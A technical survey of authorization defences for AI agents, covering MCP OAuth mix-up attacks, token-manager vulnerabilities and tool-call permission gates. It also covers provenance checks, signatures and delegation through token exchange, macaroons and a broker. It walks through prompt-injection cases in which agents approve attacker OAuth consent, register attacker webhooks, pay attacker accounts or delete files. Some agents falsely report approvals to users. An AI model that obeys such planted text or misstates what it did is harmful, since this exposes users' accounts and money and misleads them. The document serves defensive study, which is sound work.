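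The revision also addresses mix-up attacks, in which the client is honest but one of the authorization servers it uses belongs to an attacker. Suppose the support agent connects to a malicious tool server as well as the email provider:

1. The agent application starts a login with the attacker's authorization server.
2. That server redirects the manager's browser to the email provider's login page.
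3. The provider issues a code and sends the browser back to the agent application.
4. The application still has the attacker's server on record for this login, so it sends the provider's code there to exchange it for a token.

The defence is a field called `iss`, which identifies the authorization server returning a code. Model Context Protocol requires the client to record the expected issuer before the login starts. If the response contains `iss`, the client must compare the two as exact strings before sending the code anywhere. In the example, the client would expect the attacker's server but find the email provider in `iss`, so it would not send the code.

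The revision only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`, so the Agentic AI Foundation's claim that this check "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks" is too strong for now. If the email provider omits the field, the client has nothing to compare. The client must reject a response without `iss` only if the expected server has advertised support for the field, and in a mix-up attack the expected server is the attacker's. The MCP project expects to make the field mandatory in a later revision.

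Clients must also store registered credentials under the name of the issuer that created them and never use them with another issuer. If a tool server switches to a new authorization server, the client has to register again, so the new server doesn't receive the old one's credentials. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth deployments have long dealt with these concerns and that the revision spells out how existing practices apply to MCP. The issuer rules don't stop the proxy attack, because in that attack the attacker controls a client and every authorization server is honest.

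### When many agents share a token manager

Platforms for building agents often run a token manager, a service that stores OAuth tokens so that each agent's developer doesn't have to. The agent keeps only a connection ID for each combination of tool, agent and user. In OAuth, a single client normally starts the login, receives the authorization code and stores the token. With a token manager, the agent's website knows which user is logged in, but the token manager receives the code. No OAuth standard specifies how the two should coordinate.

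Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Back to the Future*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, reported 16 vulnerabilities in seven token managers. In each, a code or token ended up with the wrong user, agent or tool:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Cases | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-user, unfinished login | The victim completes a login that the attacker started, and the victim's token joins the attacker's connection | 5 | Check that the same user starts and finishes the login |
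| Cross-user, open redirect | The token manager forwards the code to an address the attacker chose | 2 | Match the address exactly |
| Cross-agent, shared client ID | Consent to one agent also covers the attacker's agent | 3 | Give each agent its own client ID |
| Cross-agent and cross-tool | A code from an honest tool's login goes to the attacker's tool | 6 | Give each tool of each agent its own redirect address |

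The unfinished login resembles the captured link in the proxy attack, but it's harder to fix because the token manager can't read the user's session on the agent's website. One solution is for the token manager to redirect the browser to that website, which then identifies the logged-in user. This extra redirect caused both open-redirect cases, which were in Microsoft's Credential Manager, because an attacker could choose where it led. Luo and colleagues showed that one of these flaws could expose a victim's Outlook email.

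The redirect also doesn't work for agents inside messaging apps, because a browser can open the app but can't easily return the user's login to the conversation. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, instead has the user copy a PIN from the browser into the chat.

The shared-ID variant works like the proxy attack. A token manager registers once with a popular service such as Dropbox, and every agent on the platform uses that registration. If a user has approved one agent, the service may skip the consent screen when an attacker's agent requests access.

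The cross-tool variant is closer to a mix-up attack. The attacker creates an agent with a tool whose login addresses they control, and gets the victim to click a link that connects the tool. The attacker's login page forwards the browser to a legitimate tool's login page, which sends the authorization code to an address that all tools share. The token manager has recorded this login as the attacker's, so it sends the code to the attacker's server.

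Luo and colleagues demonstrated this in Copilot Studio against an agent that accepted only accounts from the victim's organization, so the attacker could not log in directly. After the victim clicked once, the attacker received the victim's code and logged in to the agent as the victim, with access to the agent's data sources and tools.

Giving each tool its own redirect address prevents this, because the token manager can then check which tool a code came back for. The MCP developers considered a similar rule for authorization servers but rejected it. Model Context Protocol's *Recommend issuer claim for auth* explains that a metadata document is a fixed file and can't list a separate address for every issuer a client might meet. They chose the `iss` field instead, which works with every registration method.

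Microsoft fixed all four vulnerabilities in its two token managers. Across all seven products, Luo and colleagues listed eight vulnerabilities as fixed, one as being fixed and seven as still present. The company Arcade also updated a proposed MCP extension for logging in to outside services after Luo and colleagues pointed out that it might allow unfinished-login attacks. Two of the products with remaining flaws are identified only by descriptions such as "Top Agentic AI Toolset", so agent developers would have to ask their provider which of these defences it has.

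### When the agent presses "approve"

Most of these defences rely on a person reading a consent page. A browser agent, which operates web pages in its user's logged-in browser, can press the consent button instead. Hossen, whose tests showed that written instructions do not reliably enforce permissions, measured how often this happens.

The tests ran in June 2026 on a local server, with agents built on the open-source framework browser-use and powered by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. The server treated every request from the agent's browser as coming from the logged-in user. Hossen used two tasks:

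- **Granting access.** The user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page claims that an access review is blocking the work and tells the reader to choose the default positive option. A link leads to a consent page where an outside application, Billing Export Helper, requests access to the user's account.
- **Registering a webhook.** The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide lists a webhook, a web address to which a service will send the account's billing events, and the address belongs to the attacker.

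Without a defence, the agents completed the attacker's action in all 73 runs (53 access grants and 20 webhook registrations). The notes presented the approval as a step towards finishing the task and never told the model to ignore that task. The agents reported the approval to the user as progress. When Hossen replaced the notes with harmless ones, none of 92 runs sent a request. The webhook runs are the better comparison, because the harmless version of the consent task also lacked the link to the consent page.

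Whether the agents approved access depended on the model and the wording. On a version of the pages that labelled the parties' roles, GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs with a direct note and in none of 10 with a less direct note in small print. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in all 10 runs with the direct note and in 4 of 10 with the other. The success rate of 73 out of 73 therefore applies only to two particular models shown a direct, visible note.

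The written instruction also worked better on labelled pages. With the instruction in place, 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on neutral pages, but only 1 of 10 succeeded on pages that marked the note as untrusted and used terms such as "OAuth consent". The two versions differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear. But a developer who tested only the labelled version would have greatly overestimated the defence, because real attackers have no reason to label their text.

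The defence that worked was a check in the service itself, which compared each request with a record of what the task authorized. The record listed the client and account for an access grant, or the exact address for a webhook. A request to summarize a page authorized neither action. Agents often tried again after a rejection, but the service refused all 103 of their requests. It allowed the action in all 73 control runs where the user's task had named it.

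The record has to name the account as well as the client. In one test, the task authorized Billing Export Helper for an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the difference and declined in all eight. A record containing only the client's name would have let those five approvals through.

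Blocking the request didn't remove the attacker's text from the agent's answer. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the agent's summary listed approving the access review as a next step. In two others, it falsely stated that access had been approved. A user who trusts the summary might then press the button themselves. Hossen recommends that the application show the service's decision directly to the user.

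The check is harder to build outside a test. Hossen's software derived the record from tasks in two fixed forms, or took it from a configuration file, but a program that interprets free-form requests will make mistakes. A vague request such as "complete any pending setup tasks" authorizes no particular webhook, so the user has to repeat the request with the webhook's address. The service also has to know that an agent is using the session and receive the record through a channel that web pages can't alter. The test service checked the requested scope only against its own pending request, so in a real service, the record would need to include the scope as well.

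Hossen did not test MCP proxies, but the results suggest a gap in the proxies' protections. If injected text leads a browser agent to the proxy's consent page for an attacker's client, the agent may approve that client. The `state` check then passes because the same browser gives the approval and returns from the login service. A check against the user's task could stop this, but it has to run at the proxy, because the shop's agent application and the attacker's client would both appear as `mcp-proxy` at the email provider.

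## Do agent frameworks check the values inside a tool call?

Three well-known agent frameworks do not check the values in a tool call by default. They control which tools an agent has, but run a call with whatever account number or amount the model wrote. Developers can add a check. How many bad calls it stops depends on who wrote the list of permitted values, and on whether the values in a bad call differ from those in a good one.

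### What three frameworks do by default

Mellafe Zuvic, who built ScopeGate, audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks for connecting models to tools, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to payment functions. Mellafe Zuvic looked for per-call authorization that gives the same answer each time and denies the call if the check fails or breaks. All three had tool gating by default, but none had such a check.

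Mellafe Zuvic sent a payout call for `acct_ATTACKER_999` through LangChain's default dispatch, the code that takes a model's tool call and runs the matching function. The payout function ran, but the same call failed when ScopeGate was placed in front of the function. The payment backend was a mock-up, so no money moved.

Mellafe Zuvic presents this as a gap in the defaults and does not claim a vulnerability in any of the products. That seems fair, since a framework can't know which accounts a shop has verified. But a developer who registers a payment tool and adds nothing else gets an agent that can try to pay anyone. The audit covered specific versions from the first half of 2026, so newer releases may behave differently. It did not cover the internals of Stripe's hosted MCP server.

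Vendors offer partial remedies. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes an optional component that compares each tool call with a policy the developer configures and pauses the agent when a call needs review. A person can then approve, edit or reject the call. A reviewer who reads the account number can catch a wrong one, but reviewing every 40-dollar refund would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

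Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends giving an agent a key with only the permissions it needs. According to Stripe's toolkit page, those permissions also determine which tools the agent gets. This is firm tool gating because the key limits the agent whatever the model does, but it doesn't check whether a particular refund is the right one.

MCP also leaves the permission layer to developers. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* introduces an open-source toolkit that checks MCP tool calls against a policy before they run.

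### A payout call inside ScopeGate

ScopeGate has five stages, and a call must pass all of them. Suppose a hostile email leads the shop's support agent to call `pay_merchant` with 500 dollars and the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for the tool in its policy. `pay_merchant` is there, so the check continues.
2. **Authorization.** ScopeGate compares the account with the verified set, which contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The two differ, so it denies the call, and the payment service never receives it.

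Had the model written the verified account, three stages would remain:

3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling. This excludes NaN, a special value that programs use for "not a number". Every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a careless rule that denies amounts greater than 1,000 dollars would let it through.
4. **Idempotency.** The call must carry an idempotency key.
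5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses anything that no rule has explicitly allowed.

In the published algorithm, ScopeGate's idempotency stage requires a key to be present but doesn't itself detect whether the key has been used before. ScopeGate can therefore allow the same approved call twice, and the service behind it has to prevent a double payment.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate against 48 fixed variants of unauthorized calls, including altered tool names, values of the wrong type, strange amounts, missing keys and lookalike characters. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a further run, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker and had 40 attempts to get an unauthorized call past ScopeGate. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed outputs and two harmless calls. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls.

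These results are good evidence that the code does what its author intended, but they can't rule out a bypass. More attempts of the same kind would add little, because an exact comparison gives the same answer every time. The kinds of attack that the tests left out matter more. Mellafe Zuvic lists timing attacks, attempts to corrupt the policy in systems with several agents, and DNS rebinding, in which a host name starts to point to a different machine after the check.

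The evidence on legitimate calls is weaker. ScopeGate allowed all ten in the main control test, but a gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about a tenth of the time.

The study also reports how often models wrote the bad call. GLM-4.5-air and GPT-4o-mini each did so in 10 of 10 trials when the attack looked like a routine update from the finance department, as did Latam-GPT in a Spanish-language scenario. There were no breaches, but only because ScopeGate denied all 30 calls, not because the models resisted. Stronger models may attempt such payouts less often, but ScopeGate's decisions don't depend on how often models attempt them.

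### Why the policy must come from outside the model

ScopeGate's operator-written lists suit a shop with one supplier, but not an assistant whose user may want to pay anyone. Some systems therefore write a new policy for each task. In Progent, for example, a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools with limits on their arguments, and ordinary code enforces the list. The model writes the initial policy before the agent runs any tool, so a hostile email can't influence that policy, provided the text the model reads really came from the user.

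*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how this condition can fail in long sessions. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the application has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. Software that derives a policy from the latest user message then treats the summary as the user's own words, even where it repeats text from a hostile document.

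In one experiment, a user had stated which account should receive the rent, then asked the agent to pay it. A notice from the attacker gave a different account as plain data, without any instruction. The policy derived from the summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another. The policy derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

Progent's own integrations derive the policy only once per session, at the first request. This avoids the problem, but agents completed only 12% of the later tasks. Fei and colleagues changed Progent to derive a policy for each request, which raised completion to 68% but made the policy depend on the summary.

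Fei and colleagues also prove that a better summarizer can't solve this. Let p_L be the probability that the policy allows a value when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and p_A the probability when the attacker wrote it. If the software has only the text, without reliable information about who wrote which part, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the distributions of honest and forged inputs. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who copies the format and typical values of a real rent notice can bring the distance to 0, and the policy then allows the forged account as often as a real one. The strongest summarizers flagged injected instructions, which have no honest counterpart, but rarely flagged a false account number.

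With the repair, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy generator receives only the user's messages, in full and in order. The application attaches an authentication code to each message when it arrives, so that later changes can be detected. If any message is missing, altered or out of place, the agent gets an empty policy and can't act. Fei and colleagues repeated 40 attack runs with this repair, and no attacker action succeeded. The repair helps less when the user leaves the value to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file", because the user's messages then contain no account to compare.

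A company's policy document is another source that a hostile email can't change. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model translates the document into rules once, before deployment, and ordinary code enforces them. The paper reports translation errors that give some support to Mellafe Zuvic's rule against policies that a model helped to draft. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

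A missing rule is harder to notice in testing than one that blocks too much, and it may stay hidden until someone exploits it. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for agent policies, states that its monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy omits. If a model helps draft a policy, a person still needs to check it against the original document for omissions.

### Checking where a value came from

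Rules fixed in advance and policies derived from a request fail on different tasks. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, using the same open model. Without protection, 46.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.6% with Progent and none with NOMOS.

Twelve of the sixteen attacks that got past Progent involved two requests: to pay a bill "like last month" and to pay a bill in a named file. Neither request contained an account number, so the derived policy did not restrict the recipient. NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. This stopped the attacker, but it also blocked the legitimate payment for the bill in the file, because the correct account appeared only in that file.

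ToolFence handles such a bill by specifying where the recipient must come from. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, start with an isolated model that reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It produces a set of grants, each of which covers one tool and a limited number of uses. Li and colleagues call these grants capabilities, but they are records in the permission layer and not references that the agent holds. A grant assigns each argument one of three conditions:

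- **Attested:** the value must exactly match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the value must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session, such as the tool that reads the bill.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because a bad choice would not affect what the call is authorized to do.

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the grants. The tool and all sensitive arguments must match, the task must have reached the right stage, and the grant must have a use left. If a user authorizes one payment of $100 to BillPay and a hostile message leads the agent to propose paying $100 to Mallory, the code denies the call because the recipient doesn't match, even though the tool and amount do.

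The first model can overlook a necessary step, for example if a user asks to email a file without mentioning that the agent must search a cloud drive for it. ToolFence then passes the missing step to an isolated model, which can approve a new grant. The monitor still checks the concrete call against that grant before the call runs.

Li and colleagues tested this design on four collections of attacks. The table gives the results with the model Qwen3-max:

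| Test | Where the attack is | Attacks that succeed without a defence | With ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of MCP tools | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Several records that the agent reads during a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

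Performance on ordinary tasks drops slightly, by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program and an interpreter then tracks all data through it, took 81.7 seconds.

The checks on arguments stop many attacks. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to approve new grants barely changed security, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than with no defence. A plan fixed at the start was therefore too rigid for these tasks.

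In a separate test of 285 unauthorized calls, checking the tool alone stopped 31. Checking where values came from stopped another 23, checking the stage of the task stopped 113 more, and limiting the number of uses stopped another 113. Li and colleagues deliberately included calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls, so these counts don't show that origins matter less than stages or limits.

Five calls passed every check, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The value had the origin that the policy required, and Li and colleagues accept this as a basic limit of checking origins. A bill file has the same weakness, because the account in a bill written by the attacker satisfies the derived condition.

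The attacks in AgentLAB exploit a different weakness by spreading their instructions over several records, so that a harmful step looks necessary to the task. The reviewing model may then approve a grant that is too broad, and ordinary code will enforce it.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes a value that merely appears in outside content from one that the content proposes for an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result contains the report's file identifier, which the agent needs, and a request to send a copy to an outside address. The paper's system, SARA, records that address as a recipient proposed by outside content. The agent can then use the address only if the user's request independently supports it, even if the address later appears in other tool results.

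In tests with two small models on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a collection of less predictable tasks, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded with SARA, compared with 15.8% to 33.3% without it. SARA relies on a model to recognize when content proposes an action, so unlike ScopeGate's comparison, it can give a wrong answer even when the policy is right.

### What a valid signature proves

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested signing as a way to verify the origin of content, using agents that could delete files in a sandbox. Each legitimate record in the agent's memory carried a code computed from its text and a secret key, which Leong calls a signature. Software outside the model checked the signature before admitting a record, and rejected records that were too old or that it had already accepted. To delete a file, the agent also needed a separate token for a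 particular folder. The model never saw this token, and other software checked it against the path in each call.

Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the record was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and the software rejected every one before the model could read it. Leong treats this as a test of whether the code works, not of how well it resists a determined attacker, because the software is designed to reject a wrong signature.

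In other trials, a legitimate program had signed text that an attacker controlled. The signature was valid, so the software admitted the record, and the text told the agent to delete files:

| Agent's token | Files named in the text | Trials | Deletion attempts | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 150 | 123 | 0 |
| For one folder | Outside the folder | 108 | 86 | 0 |
| For one folder | Inside the folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |

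The token check blocked every attempt to reach a target outside the folder. In 34 of those attempts, the path went through a link inside the folder that led out of it. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed all 34, but Leong's software followed the link first and checked the real location.

Files inside the folder passed the check. Leong also ran 150 trials in which the owner had approved a deletion in the folder, and the agent carried it out in 120. A limit on output length had cut off some of Claude's calls. With a higher limit, the agents made 144 of the 150 approved deletions and 36 of the 42 that the attacker wanted. The gate treated both groups alike because each deletion had a valid record, a valid token and a permitted path. The 42 trials reused a small set of texts, so the exact success rate may not carry over to other attacks.

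A signature proves only that someone with the key signed this exact text, not that the signer wrote it, agrees with it or has the authority to give the orders it contains. If the shop's mail importer signs each customer email before storing it, the signature shows that nobody has changed the email since. An email with hostile instructions gets a valid signature too, but that doesn't give its author any right to direct refunds.

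Developers can't rely on the model to detect the difference. In another of Leong's tests, all ten model endpoints carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. Leong reported in an earlier version of the paper that models often recognized forged authority and obeyed it anyway. Leong has withdrawn that interpretation because the keyword search behind it had mostly matched phrases in which the model denied seeing anything suspicious.

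### A refund nobody requested

As in the earlier example, an email can lead the shop's support agent to refund 90 dollars on an order nobody returned. If the order is real and the money goes to the customer who paid for it, even though they never asked for a refund, every value in the call is permitted. ScopeGate then allows the call if it carries an idempotency key. No list of permitted values could catch this refund, because a legitimate refund for the same order would contain the same values.

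Yu and colleagues measured a similar failure in their banking tests. NOMOS refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack runs, an attacker asked for money and the agent sent it to someone the user had paid before. With Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 came from a single task in which the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo scored these runs as failed attacks because the attacker received nothing.

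NOMOS had a rule against actions the user had not requested. But the rule counted a payment as requested if the user had named the recipient or paid them before, so it did not check whether the user wanted that particular payment. Yu and colleagues conclude that the rule would have to match each payment to a specific request for it, but they have not tested this.

For the shop, such a rule could require the order database to contain an open return, which only a logged-in customer can create. The refund tool would look up the return, take the order and amount from it, and close it after paying. The email could no longer trigger a refund, because no return exists for the order. A customer who files a false return would still get the money unless someone checks that the goods came back.

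## How can permissions shrink as one agent delegates to another?

An agent that delegates part of a task can give the sub-agent a new credential that covers only that part. OAuth Token Exchange and macaroons are two established ways to do this. Both can limit a sub-agent even if an attacker controls its model, because ordinary software checks the credential. But a language model often decides how narrow the new credential should be.

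### What a shared token leaves out

Suppose the shop splits its support work between two agents. The support agent still reads the mail, and a new refund agent makes the refunds. The support agent's token for the payment service covers refunds of up to 100 dollars on any order, as well as payments to the supplier. When a customer wants 40 dollars back on order 1182, the support agent forwards the request along with its own token. The payment service then lacks three pieces of information:

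- It doesn't know who asked. The token identifies the support agent, not the refund agent that is using it or the employee who started the work.
- It doesn't know the task, because nothing in the token refers to order 1182.
- It doesn't know the limits of the task. The refund agent could also refund other orders or pay the supplier.

The read-only limit in the invoice example was lost in the same way. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers of authority: the user, the company that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. They argue that every action should be traceable to something a user delegated, and a shared token prevents this.

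Tran-Truong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract. The agent has a worker format the summary. A hostile clause in the contract tells the worker to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. If the worker can reach that address, the terms leak. The worker might also create another agent with broader access than its own, or keep using its token after the user has cancelled the task.

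A narrower permission can stop such an attack even when the injection works. In one run described in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B had to summarize `inventory.csv`. A tool result contained an instruction to read `payroll.csv` instead, and the model tried to. The server returned the payroll file with a broad bearer token but refused the same request under each of the policies limited to the task.

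### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

An agent can act for a user in two ways, which the OAuth Token Exchange standard, *RFC 8693*, calls impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the agent's token identifies only the user, so a service can't distinguish the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them.

To get a delegation token, a client sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the user, and an actor token, which identifies the agent that will act. The client can also name the service where it wants to use the new token and the scope it needs. If the client leaves out the actor token, it can only get an impersonation token.

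After the employee's request has passed through both of the shop's agents, the refund agent's token could contain:

```
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

In the token, `aud` is the audience and `sub` is the user. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the nested one identifies the agent that acted before it. A token can also carry a `may_act` field, which identifies a party allowed to act for the user. The authorization server can check this field before issuing a delegation token.

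This restores the information about who asked, but the standard leaves several gaps for chains of agents:

- A service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If the shop learns that an attacker controls the support agent, the payment service can't refuse the refund agent's token because the support agent appears in it.
- The new token doesn't have to be narrower than the old one. The client may request a smaller scope, but the authorization server's own policy decides what to issue. A scope such as `refunds` also can't specify order 1182.
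- The exchange normally leaves the old token valid. If the refund agent receives the support agent's token and performs the exchange itself, it ends up with both. The shop therefore needs to make the exchange before the handover.
- The standard doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the shop revokes the support agent's token, the refund agent's token may continue to work until it expires.

The authorization server should also verify which client is requesting an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

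Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks support for chains. Two draft standards from 2026 are meant to add this support. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate a chain over several exchanges. The six differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Because both standards are still proposals, developers can't yet assume that an authorization server supports them.

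### Restrictions that nobody can remove

With token exchange, an agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. A macaroon, by contrast, is a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting any server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons for cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014). Each macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature.

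The signature comes from HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. The service that issues the macaroon has a root key K, and computes the first signature from the identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Each new caveat changes the signature, with the previous signature serving as the key:

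sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The macaroon contains only the latest signature. Suppose the payment service issues the shop a macaroon that allows any refund from the shop's account, with the signature s₀. The shop narrows it in two steps:

1. Before giving the macaroon to the support agent, the shop's software adds the caveat "amount ≤ 100". The new signature is s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 100").
2. Before the support agent hands over the refund, its application adds the caveat "order = 1182 and amount ≤ 40". The new signature is s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order = 1182 and amount ≤ 40").

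The refund agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s₂. To verify the macaroon, the payment service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the refund satisfies every caveat.

If a hostile message leads the refund agent to delete the second caveat, the agent needs s₁ as the signature for the shorter list, but it never received s₁ and can't calculate it from s₂. Changing "40" to "90" fails for the same reason. The refund agent can add "amount ≤ 500", but this has no effect because the earlier limits still apply.

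This protection depends on keeping the earlier macaroon away from the refund agent. If the two agents share a memory or a log that contains s₁, the refund agent can use the earlier, broader macaroon. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so anyone who copies the narrow one can use it to request the 40-dollar refund. A caveat can reduce this risk by limiting when the macaroon works or which network address can use it.

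A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. For example, the shop could require its order system to confirm that the customer has opened a return for order 1182. The refund agent would get a fresh confirmation from the order system and present it with the macaroon. The payment service could verify the confirmation without connecting to the order system.

Macaroons have two drawbacks for chains of agents. First, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because that requires the root key, although Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version without this limit. Second, a macaroon lists its restrictions but doesn't by itself record who added each one. The shop would need a separate log, or a caveat that names the agent, to reconstruct who delegated to whom.

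### How four agent systems handle delegation

Panduranga Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi of the company VotalAI examined delegation in *Delegation Without Trust*, published in August 2026. They assume that an attacker may control everything an agent's model writes, and they ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy.** Injected content misdirects an agent's legitimate authority, as in the invoice example.
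- **Token theft and replay.** An attacker copies a token from an agent or tool and uses it elsewhere.
- **Privilege escalation.** Injected content leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** An attacker controls a sub-agent or one of its tools, and the sub-agent has more authority than it needs.

From these threats they derive eight requirements. The last column of the table shows how far they judged MCP's authorization specification of 28 July 2026 to meet each one:

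| Requirement | What it means | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Cryptography can trace each agent's authority back to a human's grant | Partly |
| Attenuation | Each handover can narrow permissions but never widen them | No |
| Bound credentials | A token works only for the program that received it | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire soon after the system issues them | Yes |
| Rotation | The system replaces keys and secrets automatically | Unclear |
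| Revocation | A cancelled permission quickly stops working everywhere | Unclear |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to a delegation chain | Unclear |
| Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure, not the model, decides whether to allow an action | Partly |

Three entries are marked "unclear" because two tables in the paper disagree. MCP gets partial credit for rotation and revocation but none for audit in one table, and the reverse in the other.

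Dantuluri and Sundi used a different method for each kind of system:

- They ran LangGraph 1.2.10, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and observed whether its tools would execute calls outside the task.
- They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, two frameworks for building teams of agents.
- They read the MCP specification and did not test any MCP server.

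LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and were vulnerable to all four threats. MCP partly protected against token theft, because each token specifies the server it is for, but was vulnerable to the other three threats.

The LangGraph result is the strongest of these because it comes from running the software, and it also agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangChain and LangGraph. The findings for CrewAI and AutoGen show that two specific versions lack built-in checks, but not how carefully developers add their own. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

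Token exchange and macaroons help with provenance and attenuation (narrowing permissions), while other standards tie tokens to a particular program. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines these protections at every handover between agents.

### A broker that issues each token

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that combines these protections. It is a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. It works like this:

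1. Each agent proves its workload identity, which is an identity that the infrastructure assigns to a running program.
2. The user logs in, and the broker issues the main agent a token based on that login.
3. When the main agent delegates a sub-task, the broker issues a new token. The new token is narrower and short-lived, and it works only with the sub-agent's workload identity.
4. The sub-agent sends every tool call through the broker. The broker verifies the token and its restrictions without consulting a model, and records the delegation chain in a log.
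5. If the shop revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

In step 3, only the agent that a token belongs to can delegate it further. Unlike the holder of a macaroon, this agent has to contact the broker for each handover. The broker must therefore be available whenever an agent delegates, but it can also record the handover and tie the new token to its recipient.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a comparison runtime in which agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to allow. All four attacks succeeded against that runtime, but the broker blocked them. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction, guessing the signing secret or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. A random guess at an HMAC code is extremely unlikely to succeed anyway, so this last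 test is mainly useful for finding programming errors.

Dantuluri and Sundi then measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 random scenarios. The environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could perform all of them with the shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, which were exactly the actions in its assigned sub-task.

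These numbers depend on the set-up. The environment was synthetic, and a token that covers everything will always reach everything. A larger environment or smaller sub-tasks would make the contrast look greater. The broker's limit depends on the sub-task and doesn't grow as the company adds more tools. Dantuluri and Sundi also emphasize this result, which is more useful than the numbers.

The tests didn't include a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. VotalAI sells a related product, LLM Shield, and has not released the broker's code, so other researchers can't rerun the tests. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

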